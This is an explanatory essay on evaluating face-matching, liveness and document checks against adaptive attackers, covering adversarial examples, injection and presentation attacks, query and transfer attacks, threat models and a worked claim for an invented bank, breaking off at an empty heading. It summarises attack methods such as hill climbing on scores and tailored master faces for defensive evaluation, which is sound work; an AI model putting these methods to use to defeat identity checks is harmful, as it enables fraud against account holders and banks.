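# Testing whether visual verification systems withstand adaptive attackers

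## How visual verification systems work and where they can be attacked

A visual verification system uses images or video to decide whether to grant access. Banks use these systems to open accounts remotely. The applicant photographs a passport and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. Some adult websites estimate a visitor's age from a selfie, and airports and office buildings match faces at the door. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, also count when they use pictures.

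All of these systems make mistakes, and vendors measure how many they make in ordinary use. An adaptive attacker looks for those mistakes, knows or learns how the defence works, and changes method when it blocks the first attempt. Showing that a system withstands such an attacker takes different evidence from showing that it is accurate. The reasons are easiest to see by following a single check from the camera to the decision.

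### From camera to decision

When someone verifies their identity on a phone, for example to open a bank account, the app usually photographs an identity document, reads its contactless chip if it has one, and takes a selfie to compare with the portrait on the document (*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, 2026). *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into three subsystems, which validate the document, match the faces, and look for signs of a fake.

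The phone typically sends the images to a server. A liveness check, known in standards as presentation attack detection (PAD), then tests whether a live person was in front of the camera. An active check requires the user to blink or turn their head, while a passive check analyses only the selfie or video the phone has already taken.

Face matching takes several steps. *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (Mahmoudifar, 2026) describes them for a system assembled from already trained parts. A detector finds the face, and an alignment step rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in roughly standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential face-matching network, from 98.87 to 99.63 per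 cent, removing about two thirds of its errors.

A neural network then turns the aligned crop, 160 by 160 pixels in Mahmoudifar's system, into an embedding: a list of 512 numbers that represents the face. No single number stands for the shape of the nose or the width of the jaw. Training pushes the lists for two photos of one person close together and the lists for different people apart. The system compares two embeddings a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

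s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This similarity score is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system accepts the two photos as the same person. Mahmoudifar used a threshold of about 0.23. Among 400 pairs that the system had judged correctly, photos of the same person averaged 0.61 and photos of different people averaged −0.01.

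Software checks the document separately, looking for signs of tampering and comparing the machine-readable lines or barcode with the printed text. A chip gives stronger evidence because it carries cryptographic proof of its origin, which a forged picture cannot supply. However, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) notes that many remote workflows have no way to read the chip. Human review comes last. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend that trained staff back up the automated analysis and catch its errors.

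Some of these stages are much stricter than others. NIST requires a face matcher to accept two different people as the same person in no more than one in 10,000 comparisons, but it allows an automated document checker to pass up to one in ten fraudulent documents. An attacker who puts their own portrait on a forged passport will match that portrait, so the face comparison won't catch the forgery and the decision depends on the document check.

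### Where attacks enter

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a real camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a screen, a mask or a forged card. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds images or video into the system in place of what the camera captured. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics said this can happen in the camera feed, inside the app or device, or between the app and the remote service. He added that vendors disagree about which of these places they are responsible for, so a buyer can end up with a gap that no vendor has promised to cover.

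NIST points out that face matching offers no protection against injection. A matcher that works correctly will give a convincing synthetic video of the right person a high similarity score. A liveness check helps somewhat, since the injected video must also pass for a live capture, but NIST does not consider this sufficient. Its guidelines therefore also require technical controls that increase confidence that the media came from a genuine sensor.

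Whether a system catches a fake can depend on how the fake reaches it, even when the content is the same. Many document checks look for printer grain or the interference pattern in a photo of a screen. Das and colleagues explain that these checks may fail against injection, because a document that was never printed or displayed has no such traces. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) found a similar problem in age checks when it attacked ten providers that estimate age from a selfie. Pointing the camera at a second screen got past five of them and was the least effective route tried, so a test limited to screens and printouts would have made these services look better than they were.

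Das and colleagues also identify points of attack later in the process, where an intruder tampers with the score, the logs or the service's reply. These attacks don't require a deceptive image. They are ordinary computer security problems, but any claim about the whole service has to cover them.

An adversarial example, an image altered so that a model gives the wrong output, can be injected or shown to the camera. Injection can deliver the pixels roughly as the attacker computed them. If the image is printed and held up to a camera, lighting, angle, blur and compression may each spoil a delicate alteration. Mahmoudifar applied his alterations later in the pipeline, to the face crop after detection and alignment, and says his results therefore measure the embedding and matching stages, not the complete pipeline.

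### Adversarial examples and three ways to find them

Write x for an image, f(x) for the model's output and d for a small change to the image. The altered image x + d is an adversarial example if

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on how far the altered image may differ from the original. A common measure of the difference is the largest change to any single pixel value. In face matching, e(x) is the embedding of the attacker's photo, v is the embedding stored for the victim and τ is the threshold. An impersonation needs s(e(x), v) < τ before the change and s(e(x + d), v) ≥ τ after it. The altered photo need not resemble the victim to a human eye. An attacker may also want to push a score below the threshold so that the system fails to recognise someone, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation.

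How an attacker finds d depends on what they can access. In a white-box attack, they have the model and can calculate which way to change each pixel to raise the score. Mahmoudifar did this with 200 pairs of different people, all of which the system had correctly rejected. He set a budget of at most 0.01 of change per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, which is little more than one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The stronger of his two methods got 165 of the 200 pairs accepted. With a fifth of that budget, it got 23 accepted, so an attack success rate means little unless the budget is reported with it.

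In a query attack, the attacker uses the system's responses to refine each attempt. If a service returns its similarity score, for example, the attacker can submit a photo that scores 0.10, alter it slightly, keep the change if the score rises to 0.12, and repeat. This is called hill climbing, and Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, give it as a reason why a biometric system should return only "accept" or "reject". The attacker learns much less from each decision than from a score, and a cap on attempts limits the attacker further.

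In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then tries it on the target. This often works because separately trained networks tend to rely on some of the same faint patterns in images. The attacker needs only one query to the target, but cannot be sure beforehand that the image will fool it. The success rate depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

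Query and transfer attacks are both black-box, meaning that the attacker can't see the model's internals, but the attacker may still know more about the system than that label suggests. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, observe that several services rent their face matching from a commercial provider, and that outsiders can often learn which one. Anyone can then buy access to the same matcher and study its scores without touching the service they plan to attack.

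### Error rates and the threshold

Several rates come up often in discussions of these systems, and they measure different things and have different denominators. The last column gives the limits NIST sets for identity checks.

| Rate | What it measures | NIST limit |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Share of comparisons between two different people that the matcher accepts | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match rate | Share of comparisons of one person with themselves that the matcher rejects | 1 in 100 |
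| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Share of presentation attacks of one type that the liveness check takes for genuine | – |
| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Share of genuine presentations that the liveness check takes for attacks | – |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | Share of presentation attacks aimed at impersonation that the system accepts | below 7 in 100 |
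| Document false acceptance rate | Share of fraudulent documents that the document check passes | 1 in 10 |
| Document false rejection rate | Share of genuine documents that the document check fails | 1 in 10 |
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | – |

An international testing standard defines APCER and BPCER, but attack success rate has no fixed definition, and authors choose their own denominator. Mahmoudifar counts only pairs that the system judged correctly before the attack. This is a sensible way to isolate the attack's effect, but it gives a different rate from counting all attempts.

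The threshold ties the two matching errors together. Mahmoudifar's test results, scaled to 1,000 comparisons of each kind, show how:

| Threshold | Different people accepted | Same person rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Where the two error rates are about equal | 83 of 1,000 | 83 of 1,000 |
| Raised until 1 per cent of impostor pairs pass | 10 of 1,000 | 179 of 1,000 |

Raising the match threshold kept out 73 more impostors but turned away 96 more genuine users. This student system could not meet both of NIST's matching limits at once, because it already rejects 18 per cent of genuine pairs at a false match rate 100 times higher than NIST allows. Better matchers separate genuine and impostor scores more cleanly, but their operators must still trade false matches against false rejections. Liveness checks also have an adjustable threshold, so an APCER means little without the BPCER measured at the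 same setting.

### Errors by chance and errors by search

Even without an attacker, error rates vary with lighting and phone model. Howard and colleagues had 634 paid volunteers take selfies on three phones, then ran the images through nine commercial liveness checks that vendors had tuned to reject about 1 per cent of genuine users. In office lighting, seven of the nine stayed below 3 per cent on every phone, but in dim light only one did. The worst case went from rejecting almost nobody to rejecting 66 per cent of genuine users on one phone model. These errors came from dark rooms and the way particular cameras handle them, and an operator can reasonably estimate such errors by sampling the rooms and phones its customers use.

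A false match rate does not account for an attacker who chooses what to show the system. It is an average over pairs of people drawn from a test set, and it gives the chance that a stranger who simply shows their own face will pass as somebody else. This is called a zero-effort attack, and *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020) describes it as the risk of random success. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (2009) objected that real impostors present the victim's data or an imitation of it. They need one input that works, and an average over ordinary faces is very weak evidence of whether such an input exists or how hard it is to find.

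In a toy example from Zhao and colleagues, a system describes each sample by one number between 0 and 1. All of the legitimate user's samples fall below 0.5 and everyone else's fall above it, so a threshold of 0.5 produces no errors on real people, but a number picked at random still gets in half the time. They found the same gap in working systems that they rebuilt from the literature, one of which had a false positive rate of 3 per cent but accepted random inputs 78 per cent of the time. The result is limited to classifiers trained separately for each user and to attackers who can submit feature values directly, bypassing the camera. Zhao and colleagues also found an easy remedy, which brought the acceptance of random inputs below the false positive rate in 15 of 16 configurations. Ordinary accuracy testing would not have revealed the weakness or shown that the remedy fixed it.

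Paik and colleagues test an attack under conditions closer to those of a live service. Their attacker gets between 5 and 30 attempts, sees only "accept" or "reject", and knows nothing about the victim. Earlier researchers had proposed "master faces" for this situation, synthetic faces that each match many people, but follow-up studies found them no better than chance against modern matchers. Paik and colleagues tailored such faces to a matcher by spending at most $100 to study it through a commercial interface. Against systems set to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, their faces succeeded 2 to 8 times as often as zero-effort attempts. At 1 in 100,000, they succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often.

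Thirty zero-effort attempts at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 succeed about 0.3 per cent of the time, and eight times that is roughly 2.5 per cent. This is still a modest risk for one account holder, but an attacker working through a thousand accounts would break into about 25 instead of 3. The published false match rate would be the same in both cases.

### CAPTCHAs reverse the roles

In a face check the attacker alters the image and the defender's model has to get the answer right anyway. Some CAPTCHA designers have turned this around. They add the adversarial change themselves, to the puzzle image, in the hope that an automated solver will misread it while people still see what it shows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, place these adversarial CAPTCHAs in a wider family of protective uses, along with filters that hide faces from unwanted recognition.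 In simplified form, the designer wants

F(g(x + d)) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where F is the attacker's solver, y is the correct answer, and g is anything the attacker does to the image first, such as compressing it or smoothing away the added pattern. The budget ε now protects the human user, who still has to be able to solve the puzzle.

The designer cannot inspect F, so they compute d on a surrogate and depend on transfer to solvers they have never seen, including ones that do not exist yet. They also move first, because the website cannot change an image once it has served it, whereas the attacker can clean the image up, retrain the solver or switch to another one. White-box tests are therefore weaker evidence for an adversarial CAPTCHA than for a face matcher. A white-box attack is the worst case for a face matcher, so surviving one is strong evidence. For an adversarial CAPTCHA, as Zhang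 and colleagues point out, defeating a solver that the designer had in hand is the easy case, and the harder test uses a solver that played no part in the design. They credit three of the 16 CAPTCHA methods in their table with evidence of the harder kind.

The same transfer rate can therefore help a CAPTCHA designer but hurt a bank that checks faces. Suppose that 70 per cent of altered images fool a model that wasn't used to make them. If that model runs the bank's face check, the bank has a serious problem. If it is a bot's CAPTCHA solver, the alterations stop most attempts, but the bot still reads the other 30 per cent. If the website offers a fresh puzzle after each failure, the bot needs between three and four attempts on average to get in.

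## Defining the attacker and the claim to be tested

A claim that a system is robust can be tested only if it specifies, before testing starts, the attacker, the attacker's access and budget, and a success rate that the attacker will not exceed. Without these details, the vendor can dismiss any successful attack. If a tester gets a fake face past the check, the vendor can reply that no real criminal would go to such trouble, that the tester used last month's version of the app, or that the company never promised to stop injected video.

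A threat model describes the attacker. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI models that predict how their surroundings will change, argues that a claim about an attack is meaningful only under an explicit threat model. The same is true of a claim about a defence. For a visual verification system, the threat model covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, number of attempts, money and time, and point of entry. The claim to be tested combines this threat model with a pass criterion. It is safer to base these details on what attackers have done than to imagine them.

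### What known attackers did

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, he joined video calls with a company that issues certificates for signing documents electronically. Police say he held up a forged identity card while software changed his face on screen to match the card in real time. He made 38 attempts with the identities of more than 30 real people, and investigators believe he wanted the signatures for later frauds. The company had already noticed a run of fraudulent requests when the software lagged for about a second during one call and staff saw his real face. Police linked him to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, most of the lines taken out in stolen names. They have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded, as Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows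 digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) points out.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN (2024), found that from 2023 on, more of the suspicious activity reports filed by banks and other financial institutions described suspected deepfakes. Criminals had altered or generated the photos on identity documents, and some had combined them with stolen or invented personal details to make a "synthetic identity". Some opened accounts with these fakes and used the accounts to launder the proceeds of other frauds. Institutions often found the fakes only when they re-examined the account-opening documents, after the first check had missed them.

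Other frauds are much simpler. El Faro de Melilla, a Spanish newspaper, describes criminals who advertised a flat for rent and asked an interested tenant for identity documents. They changed the photo, signature and address on the victim's card. The newspaper does not mention AI in its account of the forgery. The criminals opened accounts at several banks, and the victim then discovered two loans in their name totalling more than €60,000.

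Police and banks can only describe the attacks that somebody noticed. If N is the number of attacks and q is the share that someone detects, the record contains

D = N × q

and nobody knows N or q separately. Forty detected frauds could mean 50 attacks with 80 per cent detected, or 4,000 attacks with 1 per cent detected. The frauds on record may also differ from the ones that are missing. The Murcia suspect's software lagged at a bad moment, and a better setup might have left nothing for the staff to see. FinCEN's material probably leans towards accounts that moved money in ways that attracted attention. The cases do prove that a method exists and that somebody thought it worth trying. They can't tell a bank how often criminals use it or how often it works, and a method's absence from the record is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

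### Filling in the fields

The attacker's goal comes first because it changes the arithmetic. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time and that the service allows three attempts per identity. If attempts are independent, the chances are:

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Impersonate one particular person | 1 − 0.99³, or about a 3 per cent chance |
| Get in as any one of 100 people | 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about a 95 per cent chance |
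| Open as many accounts as possible with 100 identities | about 3 accounts on average |

A vendor who doesn't specify the attacker's goal can quote the 3 per cent figure to a bank when the 95 per cent figure is the one that matters to it. The Murcia suspect tried more than 30 people, so he does not seem to have needed a particular victim. An attacker with a synthetic identity doesn't need a victim. Assuming that attempts are independent also understates the risk, because an attacker who finds a fake that works will use it again.

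The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague to describe what an attacker knows. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares how published papers use them. The white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another, and a third paper uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows almost everything except the training data. Some black-box attackers have no data for building a surrogate, and others start with ready-trained models for the same task. A claim that a system withstands "black-box attacks" could refer to any of these. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) reports that transfer attacks are weaker when the surrogate's training data and architecture differ from the target's. A test that uses such a surrogate can therefore make a weak system look strong. It is better to list what the attacker knows than to use a label: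 which company supplies the matcher, which version is running, what the liveness check looks for, and whether a person reviews the result.

Access covers what the attacker can do to the system and what they see in return. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target repeatedly and whether the target returns only a label, a few top answers or a full set of confidence scores. An identity check may show no score but still tell a rejected applicant whether the face or the document was the problem, so an attacker knows which one to work on. If the claim doesn't specify access, a laboratory may test through a developer interface that applicants never see, or may test only the app even though anyone can rent the same matcher elsewhere. Results from one setting may not carry over to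 another. Researchers had reported success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries, but Wu (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, attacked commercial cloud services directly and found the methods less effective there.

A limit on attempts needs a unit, such as attempts per person, per phone number or per device. The Murcia suspect averaged fewer than 1.3 attempts per identity, so a limit of three per person would hardly have affected him. A limit per phone number or internet address would have done little, because he had 320 phone lines and hid his address. A limit per device might have slowed him down, though he had 24 devices. A plain count also treats all attempts alike, but *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* argues that an attempt flagged as malicious hurts the attacker more than one that passes unnoticed, because it can lead to throttling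 or a suspended account. The paper presents attacks that cut the number of flagged attempts by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but often by making many more attempts in total. A threat model should therefore state both how many attempts the attacker may make and how many the service may flag before it blocks the attacker.

Researchers rarely report how much money or working time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021, and classed 88 as work on attacking or defending machine learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted people's working time. Query counts are a poor substitute for these figures. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries and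 was the first of them to submit. If the claim doesn't state how much money and time the attacker has, a tester can try for an afternoon, find nothing, and report a pass, even though someone prepared to spend a month might succeed.

A budget also lets the bank ask whether an attack would pay. Suppose an attacker spends F on preparation and c on each identity, succeeds with probability p, and gains V from each account. With n identities, the attack pays on average if

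n × p × V > F + n × c.

Suppose an attack has a fixed cost F of €500, a cost c of €20 per identity, a success probability p of 0.1 per identity and a payoff V of €2,000 per success, all invented figures. With one identity, the attacker spends €520 for an expected gain of €200. With three, the attacker spends €560 for an expected gain of €600, and each further identity adds €180 of expected profit. An attack may therefore be profitable across many accounts even if it looks too expensive in a test against one.

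Claims about "liveness" often omit the attack's point of entry. Ali Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, argues in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that passing a test with fakes held up to a camera does not establish protection against injected video, or vice versa. He advises buyers to ask which attacks the laboratory ran, on which platforms and when. He has a commercial interest, but independent results support his advice. *X-rated Compliance Theater* found that three of the ten age-estimation providers tested did not appear to detect a screen in front of the camera, whatever it displayed, and that the other two routes were even more effective. Researchers carried out these attacks, so the results show a weakness but not how often anyone exploits it. Testing each route separately may also be too narrow. In Murcia, the forged card was a real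 object in front of the lens, while *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*, an article in the trade outlet Biometric Update, describes the face swap as an injection into the camera feed. A laboratory that tests documents and faces separately does not test that combination.

The pass criterion must define a successful attack and the total against which successes are counted. Machine-learning researchers usually call a model robust if it still classifies a given percentage of altered test images correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) questions whether this standard clearly applies to deployed vision systems. A bank cares whether an attacker got an account, so it must decide whether an account closed on re-review three weeks after opening counts as a successful attack. It probably should count if money could pass through the account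 in the meantime, because the accounts FinCEN describes were useful to criminals before anyone rechecked the documents. The criterion also needs a limit on how many genuine applicants are turned away, since a system that rejects everybody passes every attack test. Finally, it must specify the version and settings of the defence, so that a vendor can't test one configuration and sell another.

### Likely attackers or the worst case

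Researchers disagree about how capable the attacker in a threat model should be. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the attacker should resemble real ones. A gradient tells a white-box attacker which way to change each pixel. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then looked at about 9,000 phishing pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found decades-old evasion tricks.

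They also object that researchers attack models, while criminals have to get through whole systems. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. Much of the filter doesn't use machine learning, and the attacker gets no immediate answer. The best argument on this side is that criminals take the cheapest route that works, so a defender who spends the budget on exotic attacks has less left for forged cards and stolen documents. Apruzzese and colleagues call for precise, cost-driven threat models, and they see value in a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The cases from Murcia and Melilla fit this argument well, since nothing in the public account of either suggests that anyone computed an adversarial example.

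Much of the supporting evidence comes from other fields, however. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for software that watches networks for intruders, partly because outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it, whereas a bank that opens accounts online has to respond to anyone who applies. The lack of reported incidents is also weaker evidence here than it seems, because a subtly altered selfie that fools a face matcher leaves a log entry that looks like an ordinary match, and nobody would enter it in a database of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this point, writing that real attackers may compute gradients, that nobody can prove it yet, and that researchers should develop forensic methods to find out.

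The opposing view comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Attackers can learn a design from former employees, stolen devices or patient study, so a defence that depends on a secret design can fail all at once and without warning. The analogy with face matching is imperfect because a cipher has a short key that its users can replace in seconds, whereas a face matcher has millions of learned numbers and no obvious key among them. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard those numbers closely. But an attacker doesn't always need them. Paik and colleagues learned enough about a commercial matcher for $100, through an interface that anyone could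 use.

The best argument for testing against a worst-case attacker is that the attacker moves second. Once the defender releases a system, the attacker can study it for as long as they like, so a test with last year's attacks is weak evidence of how the system will withstand next year's. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, circumvented seven of them, and concluded that a defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has developed yet. FinCEN says that generative AI has also reduced the money, time and skill needed to get past identity checks, so threat models that assumed the earlier requirements are out of date. Apruzzese and colleagues support realism by quoting a remark that the resource-intensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks, and that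 optimising a single adversarial example takes few resources by comparison. The same remark can support worst-case testing, because once somebody has built and sold such a tool, its buyers can attack without computing anything themselves.

Worst-case testers also use gradients for convenience. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues, against the realists, that an attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep the best ones. Testers use the gradient mainly to decide which changes to try. For similar reasons, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which studies defences for language models, allows its attackers a great deal of computing power. It tests whether a defence works at all, and does not consider a defence secure in the sense that a cipher is if a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it.

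Much of this dispute concerns which attacks to include. Write A for the set of attacks that a threat model allows. The system's true weakness under that model is

R(A) = the highest success rate of any attack in A.

The realists want A to contain the attacks that a criminal could afford and would bother with. The worst-case side wants it to contain every attack that is possible for someone who knows the design. In both cases the tester tries only some of the attacks in A, so the highest observed rate is at most R(A), apart from sampling error. A test can therefore refute a claim but not prove it. If the test fails to refute the claim, how much support this gives depends on how hard the tester tried.

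A test with realistic attackers and the complete service can therefore support a claim such as "people using the methods we know of, on this budget, currently succeed no more than 2 per cent of the time". A bank needs this kind of claim to estimate how much fraud to expect, but the claim goes out of date as methods and prices change. If the system fails this test, the bank has an urgent problem. A worst-case test of one component can support a claim such as "changing the pixels of a selfie within this budget will not fool the matcher, even if the model leaks". This claim may hold for longer. If the component fails, the bank has learned that it depends on secrecy or on its other controls, which may be reasonable for a while.

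Neither test can replace the other, because a worst-case test is extreme in only some of the fields. A laboratory can give the attacker the whole face matcher and unlimited computing time and still miss the Murcia attack, where the matcher would have worked correctly because the swapped face matched the card. If a bank can afford only one kind of test, it should probably begin with realistic attacks on the whole service, since those are already causing losses. Worst-case testing is most justified for parts that many banks share or that would take months to replace.

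### Three grades of evidence

Two vendors may make the same claim on very different evidence. Zhang and colleagues met this problem in their August 2026 survey of protective image alterations, where five research communities had each worked out their own way of reporting success. The survey proposes three grades for comparing them. Each has three levels, listed here from least to most demanding for someone who alters an image to protect it:

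| Grade | Least demanding | Middle | Most demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferability: what access the designer had | White-box: the target itself | Gray-box: shared parts, such as a public base model | Black-box: surrogates only |
| Adaptability: what the protection has survived | A fixed system | Routine processing such as compression and resizing | Opponents who know about the protection and try to defeat it |
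| Deployment readiness: where the evidence comes from | The authors' own laboratory | Systems or people the authors don't control | Sustained operational use |

A bank can use the second and third rows almost unchanged. It has to reverse the order in the first row, because it is defending its own matcher and the demanding case is an attacker who has a copy of it.

The grades are separate, and a high one does not make up for a low one. A liveness check may have three years of operational evidence from a popular app without ever having faced an attacker who understood how it worked. Withstanding uninformed attackers is weak evidence that a system will withstand informed ones. Zhang and colleagues consider adaptability the point on which protection claims most often fail. They found that researchers had tested most protections, including adversarial CAPTCHAs, mainly against attackers who adapted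 little or not at all, and that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks was scarce.

However, the survey does not apply its own scheme consistently. In its table of filters that hide faces from recognition software, the deployment column records where the filter runs, for example on the user's device before upload. The adaptability column records whether the filter adjusts to the picture or can be undone. Neither column shows whether an informed opponent tried to remove the protection. Using the survey's definitions to grade the evidence afresh is safer than copying a grade from the table.

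Suppliers of identity checks lack a shared vocabulary too. In *Beyond ‘deepfake’*, Singal (2026) reports that Persona, an identity-verification company, and researchers at the University at Buffalo have launched a taxonomy of selfie fraud to provide one. Common names for attacks would make claims easier to compare, but each vendor would still have to specify the attacker's budget and the pass criterion.

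### One bank's claim, written twice

Larkfield is an invented bank that opens accounts by phone. Applicants photograph an identity card and record a short selfie video. An outside supplier provides the matcher and the liveness check, and staff review the doubtful cases. Larkfield's marketing department writes:

> Our AI-powered identity check stops 99.8 per cent of deepfakes. It has passed independent liveness testing and protects customers against even the most sophisticated attackers.

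It is hard to imagine a result that would prove this claim false. The 99.8 per cent could be a share of video files, of attempts or of attackers, and the files could be old ones the supplier used to train its detector. The liveness test may have covered only masks and screens. The bank does not say what "the most sophisticated attackers" know or how long they may keep trying, so the phrase does not define a worst case. A good detector could also reach the figure by rejecting a fifth of genuine applicants.

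The security team writes a new claim that counts campaigns. A campaign is everything one attacker does to open an account in one person's name, including failed attempts. The claim is that an attacker who fits the description below will succeed in no more than 2 per cent of campaigns.

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Open an account in the name of one particular real person who is not a customer |
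| Knowledge | Has a copy of the person's identity card and several photos; knows who supplies the matcher and liveness check and has read the public documentation; does not have the models |
| Access | Uses the public app, which shows only "accepted" or "not accepted"; can rent the same matcher and see its scores |
| Attempts | Three per identity in 30 days, on any number of phones |
| Money and time | €5,000 and 20 working days for one skilled person, spread over as many campaigns as they like |
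| Point of entry | Anything shown to the camera or fed in to replace its picture, including both at once, on iPhone and Android |
| Pass criterion | The account can receive money, even if the bank closes it later. The claim fails if the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is above 2 per cent, at settings that turn away no more than 5 per cent of genuine applicants |
| Validity | Version 6.2 of the app with the supplier's current models; the claim lapses when either changes, or after six months |

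The pass criterion uses a confidence interval to allow for luck. A handful of failed campaigns would not support a limit of 2 per cent, so before testing starts the team has to work out how many campaigns it needs.

The entry under knowledge is a compromise between the two sides of the dispute. Larkfield assumes that its choice of supplier will leak, because it can't prevent that, but it doesn't assume that the models will. It states this openly and lists stolen models, bribed staff and break-ins to its servers as untested. It also asks the supplier for a separate white-box test of the matcher. The evidence for the main claim should come from testers who know the defence, have time to change their methods, and work against the real app with the usual staff on duty. Results from the supplier's own laboratory would not be enough. Tests by such testers would reach the survey's top level for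 adaptability and, if the testers are independent of the bank and the supplier, its middle level for deployment readiness.

The team finds a gap in the claim when it applies it to the Murcia case. Someone with 30 stolen identities who succeeds 2 per cent of the time with each has a 45 per cent chance of opening at least one account, if the campaigns are independent. Larkfield could meet its claim and still lose money to this person. It therefore writes a second claim for attackers who want many accounts. In at least 95 per cent of trials, anyone with up to 50 identities and the same budget will have no more than one usable account open at any time. To meet this claim, the bank needs both the face matcher and a way to recognise when applications in different names come from the same person. The testers must be allowed to submit enough applications to find out whether the bank can do this.

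## What transfer benchmarks show about a deployed system

Larkfield assumes that an attacker does not have its supplier's models, but the attacker could still try a transfer attack. Researchers who test these attacks between public models regularly report success rates above 90 per cent. A critic could quote such a figure against the bank, and the supplier could reply with a low figure from another test. Larkfield could not learn much from either figure until it knew what the test had left out.

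### How a transfer benchmark works

In a transfer benchmark, researchers alter a set of photos to fool a surrogate and count how many of them also fool other models. They have to choose the surrogate, the photos, the algorithm that alters them, the perturbation budget and the target models. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, used a typical design. They drew 5,000 photos from ImageNet, a public collection sorted by what each photo shows, and used only photos that all their surrogates had classified correctly. They then altered the photos to fool a surrogate, changing no colour value by more than 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and gave the results to other networks. The transfer rate is

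T = (altered photos the target gets wrong) / (altered photos sent to the target).

With ResNet-50, a widely used surrogate, the paper's new attack had a transfer rate of 92.6 to 99.6 per cent on eight convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small patches. The rate was 58.5 per cent on a vision transformer, a network that relates distant parts of the image to one another. An older standard attack had a rate of 3.8 per cent on the same transformer. The budget was the same throughout, so a transfer rate from ResNet-50 is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the target.

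This design lets researchers compare attacks on equal terms, which is usually their aim, but it leaves out much of what separates a service from a model. The surrogate and the targets often share training data. Zhu and colleagues, for example, further trained their surrogates on the same ImageNet photos used to train the targets. Larkfield's supplier trained its matcher on face photos that an attacker probably can't get. The models in a benchmark also use the same list of categories, which makes the target's mistakes easy to identify, whereas a face matcher has only a score and a threshold.

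Benchmark photos are small, often 299 pixels or less on each side, whereas a phone sends a much larger photo that the service crops and shrinks. Researchers usually read only the target model's top answer. They feed the altered pixels directly to the model and can send thousands of photos without being blocked.

Some benchmarks relax one of these assumptions. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered 1,000 photos using a single surrogate and fooled six ordinary convolutional networks 88 to 95 per cent of the time. The attack still worked 88 per cent of the time when the target compressed each photo as a JPEG before classifying it, but 43 per cent of the time against a defence that used a network trained to remove adversarial noise. The comparison is rough, because the defences may not have protected the same underlying network. Even so, the gap suggests that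 a bank learns little about a service's resistance to attack if the supplier says only that it "preprocesses images".

### A test on four commercial services

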